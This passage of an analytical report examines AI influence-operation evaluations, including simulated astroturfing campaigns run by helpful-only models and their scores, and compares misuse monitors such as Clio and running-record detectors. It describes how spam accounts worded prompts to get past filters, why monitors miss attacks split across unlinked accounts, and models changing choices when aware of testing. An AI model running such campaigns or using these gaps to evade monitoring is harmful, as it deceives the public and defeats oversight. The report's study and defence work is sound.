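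In one scenario, the model has to run an astroturfing campaign to lower turnout and enthusiasm for a particular candidate. In the other, it looks for divisions between groups in a country and inflames them with emotional messages tailored to each group's culture.

The model has to keep the simulated campaign going while platforms ban its accounts and limit how often they can act. In the July version, it must also find phone numbers and email addresses before it can open accounts. It can read replies to its posts, and the operator may change the campaign's objective halfway through. This is more realistic than asking for a written campaign plan, because a model can write a good plan and still lose all its accounts soon after the campaign starts.

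Anthropic runs each scenario eight times at each of three difficulty levels. Harder levels involve more personas, different platforms and a longer campaign. The published score measures how well the model carried out the campaign. It is the median score, out of 32 points, of the eight attempts at the hardest level.

| Model, with reduced safety training | Lowering turnout | Inflaming divisions |
|---|---|---|
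| Sonnet 5 | 18.5 | 22.0 |
| Opus 4.8 | 21.0 | 24.0 |
| Mythos 5 | 24.0 | 23.5 |
| Opus 5 | 23.5 | 26.0 |
| Mythos 5.1 | 29.5 | 28.5 |

Opus 5.5 came out above Opus 5 and slightly below Mythos 5.1.

The scores are not comparable with those from spring, when the test measured the share of 70 success criteria that a model met in each scenario. According to *Agentic Influence Campaigns*, a third-party summary of that version, Anthropic found that Mythos Preview still needed substantial human direction for most steps. It was weak at managing networks of personas, coordinating posts and manipulating people at scale, and outside evaluators agreed. Even so, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 were the first models to complete more than half of the tasks.

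Anthropic reached a similar conclusion about Opus 5 in July, expecting the model to need substantial human direction for many steps of a real campaign. Two months later, Mythos 5.1 scored close to the maximum.

### Why the test removes the model's refusals

The scores in the table come from helpful-only models, which have had less training to refuse harmful requests. A fully trained Claude would score close to zero, because it refuses the task when it reads the instructions. Refusing is the right behaviour, but the low score doesn't show whether the model could run the campaign if someone got past its refusals. The helpful-only score is also a rough guide to what operators could do with an equally capable open-weight model, since they can remove its safety training.

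The refusals are only partly reassuring because both scenarios openly break Anthropic's rules. A model can recognise the problem from its first instruction, much as it would in a single-turn test. In April, the fully trained models refused nearly every campaign task, but Sonnet 4.6 failed 10% of the staged conversations, where the purpose emerged gradually.

Models also don't refuse every openly harmful task when they work as agents. In a separate test, Anthropic gives a model control of a computer and asks it to do 112 harmful tasks involving surveillance, harmful content and large-scale abuse. Opus 5 refused 93.75% of them, and Mythos 5.1 refused 85.71%, or all but 16. Across Anthropic's tests of coding and computer use, Opus 5.5 had the lowest refusal rate for malicious requests among the models compared.

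Opus 5.5 did worse than Opus 5 in the influence-operations conversations, and its helpful-only version was better at running a campaign. Together, these changes are more worrying than either alone, although Anthropic's live monitoring would stop some of the misuse.

Anthropic could learn more by putting a fully trained model into the simulated network with an innocent-looking brief. The operator might ask it to run social media for a residents' association, then use the existing mid-campaign message to reveal that the residents do not exist. A good model should notice the change and stop, even after weeks of work. This test would reveal the operation's purpose gradually, as the conversations do, while giving the model the realistic work of the campaign test.

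### Why Anthropic called the result inconclusive

Anthropic uses the campaign test to judge models against two levels of risk in its Frontier Compliance Framework. A Tier 1 model can automate more than half of the infrastructure steps in a campaign that would normally need several sophisticated actors. A Tier 2 model can run a deceptive, systematically targeted operation from start to finish with less than 10% human oversight. It must also be able to build relationships, exploit people's trust and change their beliefs over a long period without their noticing.

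Mythos 5.1 scored within the range that Anthropic associates with Tier 2, but the company classed the result as inconclusive for two reasons. The model performed at or near the limit of what the simulation could measure, so the test no longer distinguished clearly between levels of ability near the threshold. Claude also simulated the model's targets, so the test could not show whether real people would come to trust the model or whether a change in their beliefs would last.

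The lack of real people is a good reason to doubt the results. Tier 2 is partly about relationships and lasting beliefs, and a high score for running accounts is poor evidence of either. A Claude model may also be unusually easy for another Claude model to predict.

The near-perfect score is a weaker reason, because it means the test was too easy to show how capable the model is. That should make Anthropic less confident that Mythos 5.1 is safe. If a low score shows that a model is below Tier 2 and a very high score shows only that the test is too easy, the test can never show that a model has reached Tier 2. Anthropic is developing a more realistic version and, until it is ready, would do better to treat very high scores as a provisional warning.

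It is also unclear where the Tier 2 range begins. In July, Anthropic said Opus 5 was "well below the capability needed to run an autonomous operation", with scores of 23.5 and 26. In September, it said scores of 29.5 and 28.5 were within the range. On the scenario about inflaming divisions, the two models' scores differ by only 2.5 points. Anthropic published no spread for the eight attempts, so readers can't tell how much of that difference is due to chance.

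Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, makes a similar complaint about Anthropic's biology threshold. He asks what higher score would have triggered it, and argues that the company gathers data and then makes a largely subjective decision, though he thinks most of those decisions are good. Anthropic could address this by announcing which score counts as Tier 2 before it tests the next model.

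Test awareness may affect these results too. The blogger cheema (2026) notes in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic found signs of test awareness shaping a substantive choice in 43% of its general behaviour audits of Mythos 5.2 and 32% of those of Opus 5. Those audits did not cover the influence tests, so the rates may not apply to them. On the simulated network, a helpful-only model that noticed the test might hold back, or it might be bolder because no real voters are involved.

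### Accounts, staff and audiences outside the tests

Each staged conversation covers one user in one chat. Some real operators spread their work over many Claude accounts or gave several workspaces the same instructions, and a model tested in a single conversation cannot detect either arrangement. Anthropic could make the test more realistic by splitting one scenario among several simulated users and having a grader judge their combined results.

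One model runs all the social media accounts in the simulated network, but most of the real operations that Anthropic and OpenAI exposed involved people who chose the message, approved the copy or dealt with journalists. The operators of Dark Clark, who used ChatGPT mainly for office work, didn't need a model that could work alone. Comparing two small teams running the same simulated campaign, one with the model and one without, would better measure how much the model helps such operators.

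The campaign score doesn't measure the effect on a real audience either. A model can keep its accounts active, publish on time and adapt to bans without persuading anyone. The French firm's network, for example, published thousands of articles that few real people seem to have noticed.

In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that this problem goes well beyond simulated audiences. Experiments show that AI can out-argue expert humans, but he finds no evidence of comparable persuasion in the real world. The eight-week trial of covert argument suggests this may be because persuasive conversations are rare in ordinary use. The lack of evidence doesn't prove that no covert campaign has succeeded, since a successful one would be hard to spot, but it is a good reason not to treat a score of 29.5 as a forecast of votes changed.

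Operators don't seem to be rushing to automate their campaigns either. Two Six Technologies' *More sophistication, less slop* found that Russian and Chinese influence accounts halved their number of posts between 2024 and 2026. Each country had 5,000 to 11,000 inauthentic accounts active on X, with no major increase over the period. Operators were reusing old accounts for new campaigns and had not widely adopted AI agents to create new accounts. The company suggests that operators may lack the skills to do so, or that X may be well enough protected.

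This is evidence against an imminent surge in automated propaganda, at least from those two countries. It is weaker evidence about the best-disguised accounts, which investigators are least likely to count. If a lack of skill is holding operators back, a model that can find phone numbers, open accounts and recover from bans by itself would remove part of that obstacle.

### Whether manipulation belongs among the severe risks

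Regulators and developers disagree about how serious a risk influence campaigns are. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025, includes harmful manipulation among four risks that developers of the most powerful models have to assess. The others are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; large-scale cyber attacks; and loss of human control over AI. The code is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

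The code defines harmful manipulation as strategically distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions. Its drafters gave particular attention to multi-turn interactions and to influence that people cannot reasonably detect. A company that relied on single-prompt tests would therefore miss much of what the code describes.

OpenAI, by contrast, dropped persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. The framework, which sets the company's rules for severe risks from its models, had covered persuasion since 2023. To stay in the framework, a risk had to be plausible, measurable, severe, and new compared with what was already possible. The harm also had to be immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI defined "severe" as harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

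OpenAI removed persuasion from its own framework but planned to deal with it through its rules for how models should behave, restrictions on political campaigning with its products, and investigations of misuse. It also signed the EU code, so it agreed to assess the risk of persuasion for European regulators.

There is a reasonable case for OpenAI's decision. Most of the exposed campaigns reached few people, and the effects of persuasive conversations faded substantially over several months. Governments, journalists and rival campaigners can also respond to propaganda while it spreads, which is much harder to do with a released virus. Anthropic's trouble deciding whether Mythos 5.1 had reached Tier 2 also supports OpenAI's point about measurement.

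The case for the EU's approach is that a standard based on deaths and money leaves out much of what people fear from manipulation. A false story about a candidate can do serious damage without killing anyone if it changes a close election. That damage may also be impossible to remedy, because a correction published after the vote doesn't change the result.

On present evidence, OpenAI was probably right not to treat persuasion like a biological weapon, but that isn't a good reason to stop measuring it before release. Mythos 5 scored 24 and 23.5 on the simulated campaigns, and its successor scored 29.5 and 28.5. A developer that ran no such test might not notice an increase that large until its investigators saw it in a real campaign.

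## Looking for patterns across conversations and accounts after release

Tests before release can only cover misuse that a developer thinks to look for. After release, the developer can also look for patterns of misuse across the conversations of one account or several linked accounts. This monitoring is well suited to detecting composition, but the developer has to find the related requests among millions of conversations, most of them innocent and many of them private.

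### How Clio sorts conversations

*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool that Anthropic uses to study how people use Claude and to search for misuse. A Claude model reads each conversation in a sample and answers set questions about it, such as what task the user wanted help with. Software turns each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then groups answers whose numbers are close together. Claude writes a title and description for each group, and an analyst browses the groups on a map. Two hundred requests for comments praising the same minister would probably end up in one group, even if no two shared a sentence.

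For general research, Clio hides the conversations themselves. Claude leaves personal details out of both its answers and the group descriptions. Clio discards groups with too few accounts or conversations, and a model removes any description that still contains private information.

Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio's sorting on 19,476 invented conversations whose topics they already knew. Clio assigned 94% to the right broad category, compared with 5% for random guessing. In a privacy audit of 5,000 real conversations, none of the final groups contained private information. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

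The 94% measures how well Clio sorts topics, not how well it finds misuse. To measure misuse detection, Anthropic would have to plant covert campaigns among ordinary conversations and count how many its analysts noticed.

### What Clio found

When Anthropic uses Clio to look for misuse, it turns off the minimum group size and the final privacy check, and authorised staff can trace results to individual accounts. In 2024 this version found a large group of conversations in which many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke Anthropic's rules, but the accounts were an automated spam network. Their prompts were apparently worded to get past Anthropic's normal filters, according to Platformer's *How Claude uses AI to identify new threats*.

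Clio also revealed accounts that used one elaborate prompt to get sexually explicit role-play, and others that resold access to Claude. Staff investigated the accounts before banning them, because Anthropic does not ban anyone based on a Clio group alone.

All three cases involved a lot of similar traffic, which makes misuse easiest for Clio to find. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio is no use for rare behaviour. The Bangladeshi fake-news program described earlier probably ran about a hundred times, so a random 1% sample of conversations would contain about one of its runs, too few to form a group.

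Clio also helps find mistakes in Anthropic's other filters. The researchers had Claude rate how concerning each conversation was, then looked for groups of conversations where the ratings and the filters disagreed. The filters often flagged people asking for help with their CVs and players discussing the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons monsters. They often missed sexually explicit material when users asked for it to be translated.

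### Reading a conversation as it grows

Developers also run classifiers that, like the TrajSafe monitor tested on HarmAmp, read the earlier messages as well as the latest one.

*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) tested 17 such monitors on about 6,200 transcripts of AI agents at work. In some, a user pursued a harmful project through requests that looked innocent. Given one of these transcripts and a harmless one, the monitors that judged the agent's actions would rate the harmful one as more suspicious about 95% of the time.

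The monitors were much worse at timing. Pramod and colleagues gave credit only if a monitor's first flag came after the agent had committed to something harmful and before it had finished the job. All the monitors did poorly on this when the harm was spread over several requests. That is a serious weakness if the agent is stealing data, because nobody can get the data back. It matters less for an influence operation, since a late flag can still stop future posts.

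### Linking accounts

Investigators can link accounts that share features such as a prompt template, a script or, as with the French network's news sites, hosting. After banning an operation, Anthropic builds detectors for the operators' habits to recognise the same people if they return.

New accounts are easy to get, though. Anthropic says that operators affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba used nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities, and quickly moved to another pool when Anthropic banned those accounts. Anthropic can now require users of suspicious accounts to verify their identity. This makes banned accounts harder to replace, but it also affects honest users with good reasons to stay anonymous, such as dissidents.

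### Detectors that keep a running record

A more systematic approach is to keep a record for each user and update it after every conversation. In *Magnet* (2026), Isak and Dressman do this with a checklist. Experts list the parts a harmful project needs, such as a page that captures passwords and an email that lures people to it. After each conversation, a model ticks off any parts the AI supplied. The ticks stay on the user's record, and the detector flags the user once enough parts of one project are ticked.

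Isak and Dressman compared Magnet with judging each conversation separately, using 336 scenarios. The separate checks caught only 45% of the attacks, though 96% of their flags were correct. Magnet caught 75%, and its scores imply that about 95% of its flags were correct. It used a moderate amount of computation.

But the detector can recognise only projects that experts have already broken down into parts, and a checklist of parts would work less well for influence operations. The parts of a fake grassroots campaign might be fifty short posts, a posting schedule and a breakdown of voters by age. An honest political party would use all of these too, and a shop promoting a sale would use most of them.

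*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) presents a detector that compares requests across accounts. It gives each new request a suspicion score and groups it with similar requests from other users. If a group collects enough suspicious requests, a language model reads them together and decides whether they belong to one attack. This closer reading is rare, so about 99% of traffic has almost no extra delay.

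The researchers hid simulated cyber attacks in harmless traffic and compared their detector with an ordinary monitor that reads one conversation at a time. A false alarm here means the system refused something in a harmless conversation.

| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Attacks caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Ordinary | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Running record | 81.1% to 87.2% | 2.35% to 3.09% |
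| 100 | Ordinary | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Running record | 65.8% | 1.47% |

The running record helped in both settings, though Brown and colleagues report that its advantage shrinks as harmless traffic becomes very large. Even a 100 to 1 ratio of harmless to harmful traffic probably includes far more misuse than a popular chatbot gets. At a false alarm rate of 1.47% per conversation, someone who has twenty harmless conversations has a 26% chance of at least one wrongful refusal, if the errors are independent.

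The method might work better on influence operations than on cyber attacks, because propagandists tend to repeat themselves. But a class of thirty students with the same essay question would also tend to write similar prompts, so repetition alone doesn't show that a group of accounts is running an influence operation.

Both detectors depend on identifying which requests belong together. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) shows that a running record gives much weaker protection when a service cannot link an attacker's accounts, and that reliable linking restricts access and reduces privacy.

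### One account in ten thousand

Covert campaigns are hard to detect for the same reason as rare mental health crises: even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms. Suppose that 1 account in 10,000 belongs to a covert campaign, and that a detector flags 90% of those accounts and 1% of innocent ones. Among a million accounts, 100 belong to campaigns and the detector flags 90 of them. It also flags 9,999 innocent accounts. The share of flagged accounts that are guilty is:

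$$\frac{90}{90 + 9{,}999} \approx 0.9\%$$

If a reviewer spent ten minutes on each flagged account, checking them all would take about 1,700 hours, or 42 working weeks. Banning them all automatically would punish about 111 innocent users for every guilty one.

This is why a high benchmark score can be misleading. About 95% of Magnet's flags were correct, but its test set was balanced between attacks and harmless use. If exactly half the scenarios were attacks, its scores imply that it wrongly flagged about 3.6% of the harmless ones. With the same error rates and 1 guilty account in 10,000, only about 0.2% of its flags would be correct. Pramod and colleagues report how much misuse a monitor catches at a fixed rate of false alarms, a measure that doesn't depend on how common misuse is. But they allow false alarms on up to 10% of harmless transcripts, which would be too many for human reviewers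 to check.

A second check helps a great deal if its mistakes are unrelated to the first's. If an independent detector with the same error rates examined the 10,089 flagged accounts, it would flag 81 guilty accounts and about 100 innocent ones. A second language model reading the same conversations would probably make many of the same mistakes, so it would help less. Evidence from outside the conversations, such as shared hosting, is more likely to be independent.

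Linking accounts also lets a developer use a much stricter detector. Suppose the detector caught only 10% of campaign accounts but wrongly flagged only 1 innocent account in 100,000. Among the same million accounts, it would flag about ten campaign accounts and ten innocent ones. A campaign with 29 accounts, like the one in Bangladesh, would still have a 95% chance of having at least one flagged if the detections were independent. Investigators could then look for the rest. For large networks, a strict detector and good investigators are probably better than a sensitive detector that raises more false alarms than investigators can handle.

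### What monitoring costs users

Monitoring for slow patterns requires keeping some record of what people tell chatbots, including about their debts, illnesses and marriages. A developer that deletes everything after 30 days cannot connect a request in June to one in September from the same campaign.

With a checklist like Magnet's, a developer could keep less data by deleting the conversations and saving only the ticks. But a record that someone has collected three of the five parts of a phishing attack is still sensitive, particularly if it is wrong. Isak and Dressman also suggest adapting the method to people a chatbot may be harming, such as a user whose delusion grows over several weeks. This might detect a cumulative effect, but it would mean keeping a file on the user's mental state. If developers do this, the file should be brief, soon deleted and used only to help the user, as OpenAI's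 limited safety notes are meant to be.

Anthropic tells users about the traceable version of Clio on a privacy page, *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data*. The safety runs leave out some customers, including trusted organisations whose contracts forbid Anthropic from keeping their data. This exclusion is reasonable for a hospital, but it leaves gaps in the monitoring even on Anthropic's own service.

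Summaries without names carry some privacy risk too. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) examines how an attacker could extract private information from the kind of summaries Clio produces. In a separate test that year, Anthropic gave privacy researchers at Imperial College London two weeks to identify users from published group descriptions. They could not identify anyone, although they linked one group to a popular open-source project. Anthropic will substantially raise the minimum group size, according to its *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026).

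### Honest political work

Monitoring can also catch legitimate campaigners. Before the 2024 US elections, Anthropic used Clio to look for election misuse. Anthropic's rules at the time prohibited using Claude for political campaigning, and most of the election activity it removed was general campaigning that need not deceive anyone, such as producing campaign material.

A pattern across accounts is weak evidence of deception by itself. Thirty volunteers for a local candidate may all paste in the same template from the campaign office, and a detector might register thirty accounts producing the same message. Before it bans anyone, a developer should look for evidence that the people are invented or that someone is hiding who pays them. It should also offer a quick appeal, so that a campaign can get its accounts back before polling day.

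Who should make these decisions is also disputed. In a news report carried by WDBO, John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, said AI companies were making "value judgments at societal scale without any kind of democratic or deliberative oversight". Companies would also be making a value judgement if they left covert campaigns alone, but his objection is a good reason for them to publish the standard of evidence they use for a ban.

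### Other companies' models, and models nobody monitors

When an operator uses several companies' models, each company sees only part of the work. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) says threat activity is "seldom limited to one platform". WPTV's *Evolution not revolution* describes an earlier case in which people used ChatGPT to adjust a phishing system that would run on DeepSeek, a Chinese model. In a network of fake dating apps, Claude kept up the conversations while other companies' models handled images and suggested quick replies. Anthropic shared its findings with those companies.

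The industry has a formal channel for such warnings. In March 2025, members of the Frontier Model Forum, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities, according to *FMF Information Sharing*. But the Forum's *Progress Update* emphasizes chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers and advanced cyber threats. A fake grassroots campaign about electricity prices does not fit easily into those categories. Companies still exchange tips about influence operations, as when OpenAI alerted Anthropic to the Kenyan marketer.

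The Frontier Model Forum says that uncertainty about what companies may legally share can also undermine the exchange of information, and it calls for clearer protections. Companies could start with material that reveals little about ordinary users, such as the addresses of fake news sites and the wording of reused templates. Another company could then search its own records for matches without receiving anyone's conversations.

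Sharing does not help when an operator downloads an open-weight model and runs it privately, because the model's developer never sees the requests and there is no account to ban. A company that hosts open-weight models for others could still monitor its customers. Strict monitoring of Claude and ChatGPT may push careful operators towards running models privately. Anthropic and OpenAI would then catch fewer campaigns, and might wrongly conclude that fewer were being run.

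Even so, an operator has to publish the material. If an open-weight model had written the French network's articles, the shared hosting and near-identical stories would still have linked its sites to each other. Social media companies, web hosts and journalists can find this kind of evidence whichever model wrote the text. As open-weight models improve, they will have to do more of the detection.

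### Using what investigators find in new tests

Tamkin and colleagues argue that developers can learn from real use what to test before the next release. Anthropic has started to do this with its sixteen influence-operation scenarios. Investigators can describe the steps of a campaign without copying anyone's messages, and a simulated user can then follow those steps in conversation with a new model.

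Clio could also supply the harmless conversations that these tests lack. It groups legitimate work as well as misuse, so Anthropic could learn what honest political staff, charities and marketing agencies ask for and build test scenarios based on those requests.

Tests built this way may mostly cover careless operators, because they are the easiest to catch. Test writers should therefore add campaigns that journalists and social media companies found first, especially those the AI company missed.

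### What outsiders can check

Companies publish some evidence about their monitoring. Anthropic releases threat reports and counts of banned accounts, appeals and police requests, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). These figures don't show how much misuse the company missed, and a rise in bans could mean more misuse, better detection or more false alarms.

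As with OpenAI's reports, outsiders can check the websites and accounts that Anthropic names, but not the prompts. The Express Tribune noted that Anthropic's account of a 2025 cyber campaign lacked the technical data others would need to confirm it fully.

In 2026, Anthropic gave outside researchers some access through Clio, which it now calls Anthropic Insights. Teams at Stanford, Oxford and the AI evaluation organisation METR chose their own questions, and Anthropic ran each team's questions on about 250,000 conversations. The researchers received descriptions and counts for groups of conversations but never saw the conversations themselves. Anthropic removed or redacted between 1.8% and 3.3% of the groups in each study, in some cases because they described how users had got around its safeguards. It published the rest, and the researchers were free to publish unflattering findings.

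This is an improvement, but the pilot was not designed to check whether Anthropic catches covert campaigns. It excluded business and API customers, so it would have missed the Bangladeshi operator's API requests. Each study also used a fresh random sample and did not follow users over time, so the studies could provide little evidence of harms assembled across several conversations or of effects that build up over time.

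The group descriptions can also be exaggerated. Anthropic warned its partners that if they asked Claude to name a problem in every conversation, it would find one, however minor. The instructions for writing descriptions also slightly favour groups that clearly describe harmful behaviour. Researchers can reduce the exaggeration by allowing "nothing notable" as an answer, but they would still need to see some of the conversations to know how often Claude was wrong.

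With the company's permission, an independent auditor could test the monitoring by running harmless imitation campaigns on the live service, alongside real but honest political work. It would publish nothing the model wrote. The company's investigators would not know which accounts were involved. After three months, the auditor could report how many of the campaigns the investigators caught, how long it took, and how many honest users they banned.
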